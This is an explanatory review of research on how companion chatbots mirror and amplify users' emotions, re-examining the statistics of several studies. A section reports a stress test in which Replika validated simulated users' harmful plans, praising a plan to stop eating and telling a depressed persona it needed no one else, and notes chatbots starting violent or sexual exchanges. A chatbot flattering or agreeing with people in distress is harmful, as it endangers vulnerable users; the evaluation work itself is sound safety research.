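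On average, the chatbots in the Reddit chats responded less cheerfully to grief and anger than to good news. This is probably the clearest sign that chatbots respond to what users write, because a persona that was always cheerful would respond equally cheerfully to both.

### Shared topics and shared stories

All three tests compare real exchanges with what would happen if the two speakers were unrelated. But speakers in the same chat have many things in common besides emotion, including a topic and, in role-play, a story.

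Shuffling replies between chats rules out stock replies, but it can't show whether the chatbot follows the user's feelings or only writes about the same scene. Suppose one user plays a knight at his brother's funeral, the chatbot plays his squire, and both write about graves, tears and loss. Another user jokes with a chatbot playing a talking goose. Swapping the chatbots' replies would increase the emotional distance between messages and replies, even if the squire had ignored everything the knight wrote and kept describing the funeral. Chi-squared and the regression have the same weakness because they pool exchanges from funerals and jokes, and the pooled data will show sad messages with sad replies and cheerful messages with cheerful ones.

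Role-play was one of the two dominant themes that Chu and colleagues found in the corpus, along with romantic and sexual chat. They treat role-play as a reason why chatbots are so emotionally responsive, but it could equally make chatbots look responsive when they are just continuing a scene.

The regression gives some evidence against the idea that the scene's general mood explains all of the mirroring. The researchers first tried a model that let each conversation have its own average level of emotion, but they dropped it because these averages hardly differed after accounting for the user's scores. If funeral scenes made chatbots sad throughout, whatever the user wrote, the averages would probably differ more. But such differences are hard to detect with noisy scores and fewer than three exchanges per conversation, and a scene's mood can also change from one message to the next.

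A simple control would be to shuffle replies within a conversation instead of between conversations, so that the knight's saddest message was paired with another of the squire's replies about the same funeral. If the real reply still matched better than the others, a topic that lasted through the whole chat could not be the reason. An experiment could also hold the topic fixed and change only the user's attitude to it, as with the cancelled wedding.

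Language models may also make no sharp distinction between a user's feelings and a character's. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for representations of emotion specific to the human or to the assistant. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), they found no significant ones. The model used the same representations for the user, the assistant, role-played characters and people in a story. If companion models work similarly, mirroring a user and continuing an emotional scene may be much the same process. The difference may still matter to the user, since someone who plays a grieving knight for fun doesn't need consoling.

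Chu and colleagues also write that the synchrony they observed in the Reddit study resembles patterns in human relationships, but they did not run the tests on conversations between people. We don't know whether two friends would produce a V of 0.10 or 0.40, so it is hard to judge whether chatbots mirror emotion more than people do, about as much, or less.

Chiang, Laban and Gunes (2025), in *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?*, compared machine replies with human ones, although they didn't measure emotional mirroring. They used 560 exchanges between 21 university students and a robot running on GPT-3.5, and 3,512 written exchanges between licensed therapists and people seeking advice online. They grouped the disclosures to therapists into seven themes, then checked whether the disclosures to the robot fitted any of them. About 91% did, but 93% of those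 fell into a single broad theme, anxieties and self-perception. Conversely, only 28% of the disclosures to therapists fitted the themes from the robot sessions.

The researchers then compared the robot's replies with the therapists' replies to disclosures on the same theme. The result depended on which embedding model (which turns text into numbers representing its meaning) they used. On a scale where 1 means identical, two models gave average similarities above 0.7, while the third gave at most 0.35. Chiang and colleagues treated anything above 0.5 as better than chance, but the right threshold depends on the model, because some embedding models assign high similarity to almost any two passages of English. A comparison with shuffled replies, like the one Chu and colleagues made, would have shown how much similarity to expect by chance.

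Even a robust similarity would show only that the robot wrote about the same things as therapists, not that it followed a student's feelings from one message to the next. A therapist's reply might mirror very little, for example if she answers panic with calm, so a chatbot could closely resemble a good therapist and still have a low M for fear.

### Style and emotion

Chu and colleagues tested whether emotional mirroring is just part of a general tendency to imitate the user's messages, including their style. They looked at function words, such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and negations. Psychologists often use these words to measure style because people choose them mostly without thinking and they carry little information about the topic.

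A common score for matching, which *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) applies to the length of messages, is

$$1 - \frac{|a - b|}{a + b}$$

where a and b are the two speakers' values. If pronouns make up 10% of a user's words and 6% of the chatbot's, the score is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75.

Chu and colleagues measured style matching across nine classes of function words and found no significant difference between exchanges in which the user's emotion spiked and baseline exchanges (t = 0.86, p = 0.39). But emotional matching was somewhat stronger in spike exchanges than overall. The two kinds of matching therefore don't seem to vary together, which is some evidence that emotional mirroring is more than copying style.

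The paper's heading for this result, "No Linguistic Style Matching", is too strong. The test shows only that matching did not change when users became emotional. A chatbot that matched its user's style at 0.75 in both calm and emotional exchanges would produce the same result as one that never adapted its style.

Studies of general assistants suggest that language models match users' style. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* applied a measure with the same form as M to real ChatGPT conversations, but for classes of words instead of emotions. When a user's message contained a given class of function words, the model's reply was on average 6.8 percentage points more likely than usual to contain it. Users adapted to the model by 3.5 points, and people talking to other people by 2.2 to 3.6 points. The model adapted more than its users in all eight languages in the study.

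The gap was far larger for common nouns, at 44 points for the model and 14 for users. Much of that probably comes from staying on topic, because a model that helps someone write a story has to use the word "story". A shared subject can therefore easily look like imitation. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a conference paper on 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, also separates shared subject matter from imitation. It found that speakers converged in meaning in about 77% of conversations but diverged in style in about 57%.

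Timing could explain how a model can match a user's style and still show no shift during an emotional spike. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) studied 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o. The model adapted its function words strongly in its first reply and then levelled off, while users' pronoun use moved slowly towards the model's. If companion chatbots behave like this, most of the adjustment to a user's style happens before anyone takes a screenshot, and an outburst mid-chat would add little.

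Chu and colleagues suggest that safety training has led models to match users' emotions without slipping into aggressive or toxic language. That is possible, but they did not compare models before and after such training. In many Reddit chats, the chatbot also narrates a character's gestures in the third person, which could determine its use of pronouns regardless of what the user writes.

### Who adapts to whom

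The Reddit tests pair each user message with the chatbot's next reply, so they can't show how much users follow chatbots. Comparing each chatbot message with the user's answer could show this. *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction* (Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen, 2025) made this comparison in stories that visitors to a Danish science museum wrote with GPT-4o.

Visitors and the model took turns continuing a story. When one visitor or group left, the next carried on from the same point, and the researchers started new stories each morning. Over nine days, this produced 27 stories with 3,230 interactions. Fundal and colleagues scored the valence of each passage. For each story, they then calculated two correlations, one between the visitors' passages and the model's replies, and one between the model's passages and what the visitors wrote next.

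Across the 27 stories, the valence of the model's passages followed that of the visitors' passages (t = 4.22), but not the reverse (t = −0.09). Fundal and colleagues define emotional contagion as a correlation of valence scores. In this report's terms, their result concerns mirroring, because they measured the mood of fictional passages rather than anyone's feelings.

Their method controls for shared topics better than the Reddit tests do. Each correlation comes from within one story, so differences between generally sad and generally happy stories can't produce it. Shorter episodes within a story still can. For example, if a visitor kills off a dragon, both sides may write sadly about it for several turns.

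For comparison, the researchers had a second language model play the visitor. With two models, the emotional matching ran in both directions and was stronger overall than in the museum. Continuing someone else's story evidently produces considerable emotional matching even when no person is involved, so the model's adaptation to visitors doesn't require any special sensitivity to human feeling. Fundal and colleagues did not have pairs of people write stories together, which they call an important next step.

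They also divided each visitor's session into three stages and measured how the gap in valence between visitor and model changed. If the gap shifted one way between the early and middle stages, it tended to shift back between the middle and late stages. The slope between the two changes was −0.68 for visitors and −0.45 for simulated users, and the researchers call this a rubber-band effect. It may be mostly a statistical artefact. If the gap at each stage were pure noise with the same variance, the expected slope would be −0.5, because an unusually high middle value would make the first change look like a rise and the second like a fall. The result is therefore weak evidence of a real rubber-band effect.

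*Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026) repeated the comparison in a more controlled setting with newer models. Each of 87 participants wrote a story of ten exchanges with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 or Qwen2.5. The correlation between a participant's passage and the model's reply averaged 0.232, and the correlation between the model's passage and the participant's next one averaged 0.091. Both were reliably above zero, so participants also followed the model, but less than it followed them.

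| Study | Model follows person | Person follows model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Museum stories, GPT-4o | Yes (t = 4.22) | No detectable effect (t = −0.09) |
| Controlled stories, four models | Average correlation 0.232 | Average correlation 0.091 |

A small effect on people may have gone undetected in the museum, where visitors often wrote in groups, came and went, and could type nonsense. Each of the 87 participants, however, completed a whole story. A companion user who returns every evening is more like those participants, so the museum result is not good evidence that users are unaffected by a chatbot's mood.

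A correlation of 0.232 corresponds to only about 5% of the variation in the model's valence. That fits the modest V in the Reddit chats, though the two statistics measure different things and can't be converted into each other. In both settings, the model moved towards the person's emotion, but many other factors also affected what it wrote.

In both storytelling studies, the model's task was to continue a story, and a good continuation usually keeps the mood. A companion chatbot can also reply as a separate person with its own reaction. The studies are therefore better evidence about the role-play in the Reddit corpus than about conversations in which a user describes a bad day.

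### Evidence from newer chatbots

No study published by October 2026 appears to have repeated the three Reddit tests on current companion chatbots. Several studies have measured something related, with mixed results.

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play nine troubled users, such as people with depression or an eating disorder, in conversations with Replika. They collected 1,674 exchanges and labelled each message with its most probable emotion from the 28 GoEmotions categories, the same set Chu and colleagues used. Replika's replies were mostly curious (39.8%) or caring (20.7%), while the simulated users' messages were most often neutral, approving, desiring or confused. On Character.AI, the replies were mostly neutral (46.9%) or caring (15.1%).

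Chu and colleagues left out curiosity and caring, which together account for over 60% of Replika's replies in these simulations. An analysis of the same replies using only the eight emotions would have to rely on the weaker scores that remained. The finding also suggests that the chatbot may ask questions and express concern whatever the user feels. Such a chatbot would have an M near zero for most emotions but could still seem attentive. However, Juneja and Lomidze report how often each emotion occurred in the messages and in the replies, not which replies followed which messages, so their figures can't establish how much Replika mirrors users' emotions.

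They also report that 90.9% of Replika's replies were "supportive reinforcement or mirroring", a category that covers empathy, validation, reassurance and reflective listening. The rate of emotional mirroring alone could therefore be lower. For example, a reply that Replika is proud of how the user is coping would count even if the user had expressed only fear.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which examines the logs of 19 people, comes closest to measuring M directly. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest in its next three messages. This effect is large compared with the Reddit results. However, the 19 users are a small and unusual group. Romance also tends to come in long scenes, so some of the increase probably reflects scenes already under way.

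*Closing the Affective Loop* (2026) reports a less impressive figure for a robot running on a language model. The robot's valence had the same sign as the user's 46.4% of the time with the original system, and 59.7% of the time after the researchers gave the model information about the user's changing emotions and the robot's own state. The rate expected by chance depends on how often each side was positive, but the original system clearly did not follow users closely. After the redesign, users in a negative state tended to be less negative in their next turn, and they rated the robot as more comforting.

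*AttuneBench* (2026) instead tests how accurately models infer a person's emotional state during a conversation and whether they choose the replies that people prefer. A model could do well on both while mirroring only some emotions. The people Svikhnushina and Pu interviewed wanted this kind of selective mirroring, with the chatbot returning their happiness but not their anger.

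## Amplification of positive emotion: what is raised, and compared with what

According to Chu and colleagues, social chatbots mirror emotion and amplify positive emotion. Amplification could mean three things, depending on the comparison. The chatbot could express more joy than the user does. It could express more joy than it usually does after the user expresses joy. Or both speakers could express more joy as the conversation goes on.

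Suppose the user's message about her driving test scores 0.90 for joy, and consider two chatbots with invented scores:

| | Usual joy score | Joy score after her news | Compared with her 0.90 | Compared with its usual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 higher | No change |
| Chatbot B | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.62 lower | 0.08 higher |

Chatbot A's reply expresses more joy than her message, but it would have sounded just as joyful if she had written about the weather. Chatbot B does respond to her news, though most people would find its reply rather flat. Both could be said to amplify joy, but neither row shows whether her next message will be happier.

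Chu and colleagues compared chatbots with users and with the chatbots' own averages. They did not test whether positive emotion grows over a conversation.

### Is the chatbot more positive than the user?

To compare the two speakers, Chu and colleagues averaged each one's emotion scores over the whole conversation and subtracted the user's average from the chatbot's. They also calculated Cliff's delta, which depends only on which value is higher and not on by how much:

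$$\delta = P(\text{user's average is higher}) - P(\text{chatbot's average is higher})$$

Delta compares one user average with one chatbot average, each drawn at random. The paper doesn't state the order of subtraction, but anger has a positive delta and users expressed more of it, so delta must be the probability that the user average is higher minus the probability that the chatbot average is higher. The mean difference subtracts in the opposite order, so optimism's positive mean difference and negative delta both indicate that chatbots expressed more of it.

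| Emotion | Mean difference (chatbot minus user) | Cliff's delta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimism | +0.020 | −0.254 |
| Joy | +0.015 | −0.134 |
| Love | About 0 | −0.148 |
| Fear | −0.004 | −0.111 |
| Sadness | −0.019 | −0.040 |
| Surprise | −0.023 | +0.011 |
| Disgust | −0.064 | +0.132 |
| Anger | −0.076 | +0.136 |

All of these differences except the one for sadness are statistically significant, but with 17,822 conversations even tiny differences can reach significance. Chu and colleagues count a delta as small if it is at least 0.147 in either direction. Optimism clearly meets that threshold, love barely does, and joy does not. If there were no ties, the delta for optimism would mean that the chatbot's average was higher about 63% of the time. But an average gap of 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be hard to notice in any one chat.

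Users and chatbots have the same average score for love, but chatbots rank higher. This can happen when one side expresses an emotion rarely but intensely and the other expresses it often but mildly. For example, suppose that in five chats the users' love scores are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.50, while the chatbot scores 0.10 every time. Both sides average 0.10, but the chatbot's score is higher in four out of five comparisons, so delta is 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6. The real data may have a milder version of this pattern, with chatbots adding a little affection to many conversations and a few users declaring their love outright.

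Fear has a similar pattern. Chu and colleagues write that chatbots amplify it, but users' average fear is slightly higher than the chatbots', so the claim depends entirely on the ranks.

On average, chatbots differ from users mainly in being less hostile. The gaps for anger and disgust are at least three times as large as those for joy and optimism. The spike filter probably accounts for some of that, and it probably makes the gaps for joy and optimism look smaller than they are.

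But a chatbot can be more optimistic than a user without amplifying anything the user felt. The regression on individual replies showed that chatbots became more optimistic when users were sad. If a user writes that his dog has died and the chatbot replies that it hopes tomorrow will be gentler, the reply is more optimistic than his message, but he expressed no optimism for it to amplify. Some of the extra optimism is probably consolation. Conversation averages also can't distinguish a chatbot that responds to good news from one like Chatbot A, whose persona is cheerful whatever happens.

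### Does the chatbot become more positive than usual?

A comparison with the chatbot's own average deals with the persona problem. Chu and colleagues took the replies that followed an emotional spike and measured how far each one rose above the chatbot's average for the same emotion in the same conversation:

$$\Delta_k = \text{mean of}\left(s_k^{\text{reply after a spike in } k} - \bar{s}_k^{\text{chatbot, whole conversation}}\right)$$

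They tested these rises with a paired permutation test. If spikes made no difference, swapping the labels "after the spike" and "average" within any pair would not change the overall pattern. A computer swaps the labels at random many times and counts how often the result is a rise at least as large as the real one.

A chatbot whose replies became more emotional in general after a spike would show a rise in every emotion. To check for this, the researchers also compared the chatbot's rise in the emotion the user had expressed with its changes in the other seven. They set the significance threshold at 0.00625, which is 0.05 divided by eight, the number of emotions.

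| Emotion in the user's spike | Rise above the chatbot's average | Rise beyond that of other emotions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joy | 0.084 | 0.086 |
| Love | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| Sadness | 0.052 | 0.057 |
| Optimism | 0.045 | 0.048 |
| Disgust | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| Surprise | 0.023 | 0.023 (not marked significant) |
| Fear | 0.021 (not marked significant) | 0.022 |
| Anger | 0.019 | 0.017 |

According to the paper's text, all eight emotions are significant on both tests, but the results table has no significance mark for fear in the comparison with the chatbot's average, or for surprise in the comparison with other emotions. This discrepancy doesn't affect the positive emotions, which are marked as significant on both tests.

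The three positive emotions rose by 0.067 on average, about twice as much as the four negative ones, which rose by 0.032. However, sadness rose more than optimism, so chatbots did not selectively amplify positive emotion. The classifier may also exaggerate the difference, because it probably detects joy more easily than fear.

The rises may be somewhat larger than they look. If the conversation average includes the reply being tested, as the description suggests, part of the rise cancels out. Take a chat with three chatbot replies, where the reply after the spike scores r and the other two average o. The measured rise is

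$$r - \frac{r + 2o}{3} = \frac{2}{3}(r - o)$$

A measured rise of 0.084 would then mean that the reply was 0.126 more joyful than the chatbot's other replies. If those other replies scored 0.20, this one would score 0.33, still well below a user at 0.90.

This is probably the best evidence in the Reddit study that chatbots respond to what the user has just written. Because the comparison is within one conversation, neither a cheerful persona nor a scene with a constant mood can explain the result, though a change of topic partway through the chat could.

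Calling the result amplification is more questionable. Chu and colleagues write that chatbots "selectively amplify the user's foregrounded feeling", but they compared the replies with the chatbot's average, not with the user's emotional spike. They measured something closer to mirroring. Comparing the replies directly with the spike would also be biased, because the researchers selected the user messages for their high scores.

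### Does positive emotion build over a conversation?

In one sense, amplification is a feedback loop: the user is happy, the chatbot replies cheerfully, this makes her happier still, and so on. Whether this happens depends on how strongly each side responds to the other.

Let u be how far the user's joy is above her usual level. Suppose the chatbot's joy rises by b times that amount, and her next message rises by a times the chatbot's rise. Then

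$$u_{t+1} = a\,b\,u_t, \qquad u_n = (ab)^n\,u_0$$

Joy grows if ab is greater than 1 and fades if it is less. Suppose the chatbot's replies are always more joyful than her messages, with b = 1.2, but she responds only half as strongly to its joy, with a = 0.5. Then ab is 0.6, and after five exchanges only about 8% of her initial excitement remains. Now suppose the chatbot's replies are weaker than her messages, with b = 0.8, but she finds them very encouraging, with a = 1.5. Then ab is 1.2, and after five exchanges her excitement is about two and a half times its initial level. Real conversations are messier, and scores can't exceed 1, but a chatbot can express more joy than its user at every turn without starting a spiral, and it can start one even if its replies are less joyful than the user's messages.

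The Reddit tests provide evidence about b. To estimate a, researchers need the user's next message, and preferably several more. Half of the conversations have six turns or fewer, so they contain only about two user replies to the chatbot. Those replies would also be misleading. A chat enters the corpus because the user was highly emotional at some point, so her later messages will tend to be calmer even if the chatbot has no effect. But if she crops the screenshot to end at its most exciting moment, emotion will seem to climb. Chu and colleagues suggest in their discussion that disclosure and response escalate into greater closeness, but they measured neither closeness nor escalation.

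*Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) traces sentiment from a user's post to a chatbot's comment to the user's follow-up. The chatbot, Comment Robert, comments on people's posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. Positive posts sometimes led to a positive comment and then to an even more positive follow-up. Negative posts often led to follow-ups that were more positive or neutral. But some users whose posts were positive became angry or frustrated, even when the comment sounded supportive.

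This is consistent with a feedback loop, but it is weak evidence for one. People who write a follow-up are probably those with strong reactions, and a user who posts in a bad mood may feel better an hour later without any help. The researchers would need to compare these posts with similar ones the chatbot didn't reply to. A chatbot's public comment is also quite different from an evening of private conversation with a companion chatbot, and a three-step exchange is too short to show whether any rise continues.

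In the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants exchanged messages with an AI about 12 times on average, or with another person about 11 times, and then rated how positive and negative they felt. The ratings measure feelings rather than wording, and the human conversations provide a comparison. But ratings at the end can't show whether someone's mood climbed steadily or rose at the first reply and stayed there. The much longer Character.AI sessions that users donated to Zhang and colleagues would suit a turn-by-turn analysis better.

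*Closing the Affective Loop* describes two recent methods for following emotion over the course of a conversation. ETrajEval tests whether a language model improves and stabilises a user's emotions, and AFlow models how emotion changes during emotional-support chats. Both focus on helping people who feel bad. To detect a spiral of excitement, researchers would have to run the same kind of analysis on conversations that start out happy.

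### Replika and simulated users in distress

Juneja and Lomidze studied longer conversations between Replika and simulated users in trouble. Their experiment shows how a companion can respond warmly and supportively to someone who needs something else, but it does not measure amplification.

The researchers created nine personas. Eight were male and female versions of a person with one of four conditions: depression, generalised anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or an eating disorder. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online community of men who blame women for their lack of romantic success. Language models drafted descriptions of the personas' backgrounds, personalities and ways of speaking, and a clinical psychologist chose the most suitable drafts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played the personas. As a check, the researchers had it fill in standard psychological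 questionnaires in character, and every persona scored in the severe or clinical range for its condition.

The personas used paid Replika accounts set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. Each persona began with about 40 getting-to-know-you exchanges, because companion apps may treat new accounts differently from established ones. It then went through nine scenarios of up to 15 turns. Four were specific to the persona's condition, such as asking for support in a plan to stop eating, and five were the same for all personas, such as sharing bank details or confessing feelings for Replika despite having a partner. There were 25 different scenarios in all.

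Before each message went to Replika, another model scored it from 0 to 1 for the persona's voice, relevance to the scenario and continuity with recent turns. If the score was below 0.8, the simulator rewrote the message, up to twice.

That check helps keep the conversations within their scenarios, but it makes the data unsuitable for studying emotional feedback. If Replika cheered up a depressed persona, the persona's suddenly cheerful reply might fail the check and be replaced with a gloomier one, even though a real person's mood could improve.

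Replika's replies were mostly curious or caring, so in these conversations it did not respond to distress with exuberant joy. Anger, annoyance, disgust, nervousness and remorse each accounted for less than 1% of its replies. The personas' messages varied more, and their most common label, neutral, covered only 19.4% of them.

The researchers then had GPT-5 label each reply as harmful or not, given what the persona had just written. A reply counted as harmful if it encouraged or normalised something risky, reinforced a harmful belief, or undermined the user's safety. They report that 15.2% of replies were harmful overall, although the rates for the five groups imply about 14%.

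| Simulated users | Harmful replies | Highest rate in the group's own scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eating disorder | 26.6% | 62.5%, for making up for eating and for feeling judged by others |
| PTSD | 14.5% | 56.2%, for drinking to cope with flashbacks |
| Depression | 11.6% | 46.9%, for withdrawing from other people |
| Incel | 7.5% | 31.2%, for violent fantasies |
| Anxiety | 7.3% | 0% in all four scenarios |

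Among the scenarios that all personas shared, a sexual role-play in which the user introduced a knife had the highest rate, 48.6%.

Replika did best where the danger was most obvious. None of its replies to active suicidal thoughts were harmful, compared with 6.2% of its replies to passive suicidal thoughts and 6.2% of its replies to self-harm as a way of coping. It did much worse when a harmful plan sounded like self-discipline or loyalty. When a persona with an eating disorder asked for help with a plan to eat nothing the next day, Replika praised her self-awareness and promised to support it. When a depressed persona was withdrawing from people, it replied, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

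Almost all the harmful replies were supportive or mirroring ones, which made up nine in ten of Replika's messages. Only two of the 152 other replies were harmful. When a persona said it intended to do something risky, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful, compared with 22.2% when it disclosed a past or current risk and 13.8% when it expressed a harmful belief. Replika refused or set a boundary only 23 times, 18 of them with the incel persona.

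Juneja and Lomidze attribute the failures to Replika's narrow emotional repertoire, but their data make that doubtful. When Replika redirected a conversation, which was almost always safe, 69.6% of its replies were classed as curious, compared with 40.0% of its supportive replies, which were less often safe. The harm seems more likely to depend on what the chatbot agrees to than on the emotion it expresses while agreeing.

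The harm labels also need better validation. They matched human judgments in 86.8% of 250 exchanges, but if about 15% of those exchanges were harmful, a labeller that called every reply harmless would have been right about 85% of the time. To judge the labels, readers need to know how many harmful replies GPT-5 missed and how many harmless ones it flagged, which overall accuracy doesn't show. The scenario rates also come from few messages. They are consistent with about 32 exchanges for a scenario with two personas, so a rate of 62.5% would be 20 replies from only two conversations.

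The researchers repeated the experiment on Character.AI with two ordinary companion characters, not deliberately toxic ones. Of 1,586 replies, 35.7% were harmful, including 60.3% of the supportive replies to risky intentions. The problem therefore appears not to be confined to Replika. But the researchers chose scenarios to provoke failures, so neither figure estimates how often ordinary users receive harmful replies.

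### Enthusiasm about good news in human relationships

There is a case for welcoming an enthusiastic chatbot when the news really is good. Psychologists use the term capitalization for getting more out of a good event by telling someone about it. In *What Do You Do When Things Go Right?* (Gable, Reis and colleagues, 2004), 154 students kept diaries for up to a week. They told someone about their best event of the day on about 71% of days. On those days they reported more positive emotion and greater life satisfaction than on other days, even after the researchers accounted for the event's importance and how stressful the rest of the day had been. Negative emotion was about the same.

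Happy people may simply be more talkative, so the diaries can't establish that telling others caused the improvement. The listener's response also seemed to matter. Gable and colleagues asked both members of 59 dating couples how their partner usually responded to good news, and distinguished four kinds of response:

| Response | What it might look like after the driving test | Correlation with intimacy (women, men) |
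| --- | --- | --- |
| Active and constructive | "That's wonderful! How did the parking go?" | 0.40, 0.54 |
| Passive and constructive | A quiet smile and "nice" | −0.21, −0.46 |
| Active and destructive | "Insurance will cost you a fortune" | −0.44, −0.21 |
| Passive and destructive | A change of subject | −0.57, −0.51 |

Only active, constructive responses were associated with greater intimacy. Quiet approval was associated with less, although the correlation for women was not statistically significant. In *Will you be there for me when things go right?*, Gable, Gonzaga and Strachman (2006) filmed 79 dating couples discussing good and bad events, and outside observers rated the responses. Supportive responses to good news were again associated with better relationships, so the link doesn't depend only on how people remember their partner's behaviour.

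The scale that Gable and colleagues used for active, constructive responses includes an item about a partner who sometimes seems even happier and more excited than the person with the news. The psychologists therefore count amplification, in the most literal sense, as a good response. Another item is about asking a lot of questions and showing concern, so Replika's curiosity might be a good response to happy news.

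In *Are You Happy for Me?*, Reis, Smith and colleagues (2010) tested experimentally whether enthusiasm causes any of these benefits. In one experiment, students marked on a 17.1 cm line how good they felt about several happy events in their lives. Some then described one event to an interviewer trained to be enthusiastic, while others wrote about it, watched a comedy clip or did a word search. After the enthusiastic interview, the rating of the chosen event rose by 1.03 more than that of another event. The corresponding figures were −0.12 for writing, −0.62 for the comedy clip and 0.11 for the word search.

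It is unclear from this whether the enthusiasm or the conversation made the difference. A recent summary of the field, in *Interpersonal capitalization in esports enhances players’ psychological resources and well-being*, concludes that telling others about a good event can help however they reply. But in their next experiment, Reis and colleagues had every student talk to an interviewer, who was either enthusiastic or bored. Ratings of the event rose by 0.91 with the enthusiastic interviewer and 0.36 with the bored one. The effect is plausible but not very robust, because in both experiments the key results were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11 each time) when the researchers put back a few extreme responses they had excluded.

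In another experiment, perhaps more relevant to companionship, students either told a stranger about a happy event and received an enthusiastic response, played an amusing drawing game with her, or answered her questions about such an event while she neutrally took notes. They liked her equally after the enthusiastic conversation and the game, but after the conversation they trusted her more (6.08 against 5.01 on a nine-point scale), found her more responsive and were more willing to tell her intimate things. The difference in trust remained a week later but was of borderline statistical significance. The advantage of the enthusiastic conversation over neutral note-taking was also uncertain.

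Strangers can build trust this way within minutes, so a chatbot may be able to as well. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* describes an experiment in which people felt closest to a chatbot when it replied in a warm, relational style, and tone mattered more than how personal its questions were. That experiment concerned self-disclosure in general, while Oe and Yamamoto focused on good news. Their preprint, *Sharing Positive Personal Events with a Conversational Agent to Improve Immediate Mood*, which has not been peer reviewed, describes a randomised pilot with Japanese students, set up to compare ways of presenting the chatbot.

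Customer service research summarised by the University of South Florida (2022) found that too much positivity from a chatbot could put customers off, partly because they didn't expect it to have feelings. This may not apply to companion chatbots, whose users presumably expect more warmth than customers do.

It may also matter whether a chatbot expresses more joy than it usually does. Gable and colleagues suggest that an enthusiastic response helps because the speaker learns from it what the listener thinks of the event and of her. She can't learn this from a chatbot that responds with as much delight to a sandwich as to a driving test. Students in the experiments by Reis and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the stranger was enthusiastic about everything, but someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening will eventually find out.

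## Sexually explicit, violent and abusive exchanges

Enthusiastic replies suit good news, such as a passed driving test, but users also write sexual scenes, describe violence, insult the chatbot or tell it that they want to hurt themselves. Chu and colleagues claim that chatbots amplify positive emotion in these exchanges too. They sort the content into sexual, violent, harassing and self-harm categories but often discuss it all as "harm", although these conversations need very different replies.

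### Different exchanges under one label

| Exchange | Main worry | What a good reply might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erotic role-play that an adult chose | Slight, unless the scene involves a child or the user wants to stop | Continue, and stop when asked |
| Violent fiction | The user may have real intentions | Continue, but check if the user seems serious |
| Abuse aimed at the chatbot | The user may treat people the same way | Object or change the subject |
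| Sexual advances nobody asked for | Distress, and loss of control over the conversation | Apologise and drop the subject |
| Disclosure of self-harm | The user's life | Respond with concern and point to help |

Playing along is what a user writing erotica wants from a chatbot, but it could be disastrous for a user in despair. If the share of "harmful" conversations doubled, we wouldn't know whether more adults were writing erotica or more people in despair were confiding in chatbots. The wording may not show the difference between fiction and real danger either, because a user role-playing a pirate who threatens a rival captain can sound just like a man threatening his neighbour.

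The assessment also changes if the user is a minor. Erotic role-play is the least worrying case for an adult who chose it, but one of the most serious for a child, who can't meaningfully consent to it. Unsolicited sexual advances are also worse for this reason. Age probably matters less for violent fiction, since teenagers read violent novels and play violent games, though how graphic the scene is still matters. The Reddit screenshots rarely show the user's age, so the rates Chu and colleagues report combine adults with minors.

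The character's age raises a different problem, because sexual content about a child is objectionable whoever the user is. Chu and colleagues describe one post in which a chatbot had produced such content, and the most popular comments were enthusiastic.

In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) examined the descriptions that users write when they create Character.AI chatbots. Among chatbots with a stated age, 21% in a sample of popular chatbots and 28% in a random sample included a character aged 13 to 17. Few descriptions state an age, so these are about 5% and 4% of all the chatbots in the two samples. Most of these characters were not necessarily in sexual scenes, but the researchers found some descriptions that set up intimacy between an adult and a minor.

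### Flagged content in the Reddit chats

Chu and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation classifier, which gives a text a score from 0 to 1 for each kind of harmful content. They flagged a turn if any score exceeded 0.5. The table shows the share of conversations with flagged content and how often each speaker's turn was flagged first. The counts are sums over the first four turns in a table from the paper's June 2025 version.

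| Category | Share of conversations | User first | Chatbot first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | 13.53% | 1,947 | 2,339 |
| Violence | 10.47% | 1,476 | 1,909 |
| Sexual | 7.93% | 1,268 | 1,262 |
| Self-harm | 0.75% | 164 | 70 |
| Any of these | 26.78% | | |

The four categories add up to 32.68%, so some conversations belong to more than one.

These percentages probably describe the June corpus of over 30,000 conversations, even though the late 2025 text also contains them. The overall figure of 26.78% is the same in both versions, which would be a remarkable coincidence after a filter that changed the corpus so much. The counts point the same way. Dividing each category's total count by its percentage gives the number of conversations in the corpus, and for harassment this is

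$$\frac{1{,}947 + 2{,}339}{0.1353} \approx 31{,}700$$

The other three categories give between 31,200 and 32,300. If this is right, we don't know how much flagged content is in the 17,822 conversations that Chu and colleagues used for their later emotion tests.

The counts also cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that users overwhelmingly start harmful exchanges. Users started more of them in the first visible turn, for example by 674 to 383 for sexual content, but from the second turn on, chatbots started more of the sexual, violent and harassing ones. Over all four turns, chatbots started 55% of the harassing exchanges, 56% of the violent ones and half of the sexual ones.

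This assumes that each conversation appears only once per category, which the close fit between counts and percentages suggests. Even then, the first speaker to cross the threshold may not have started the scene. For example, a user might build up to a sword fight in messages that score 0.4, and the chatbot might then describe the first wound. The screenshot may also begin mid-scene, and about one in nine speaker labels is wrong. But the data don't show that users start most of these exchanges.

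The classifier also cannot distinguish fictional violence from real violence. Much of the corpus is role-play, and a fight between two superheroes can easily score above 0.5 for violence.

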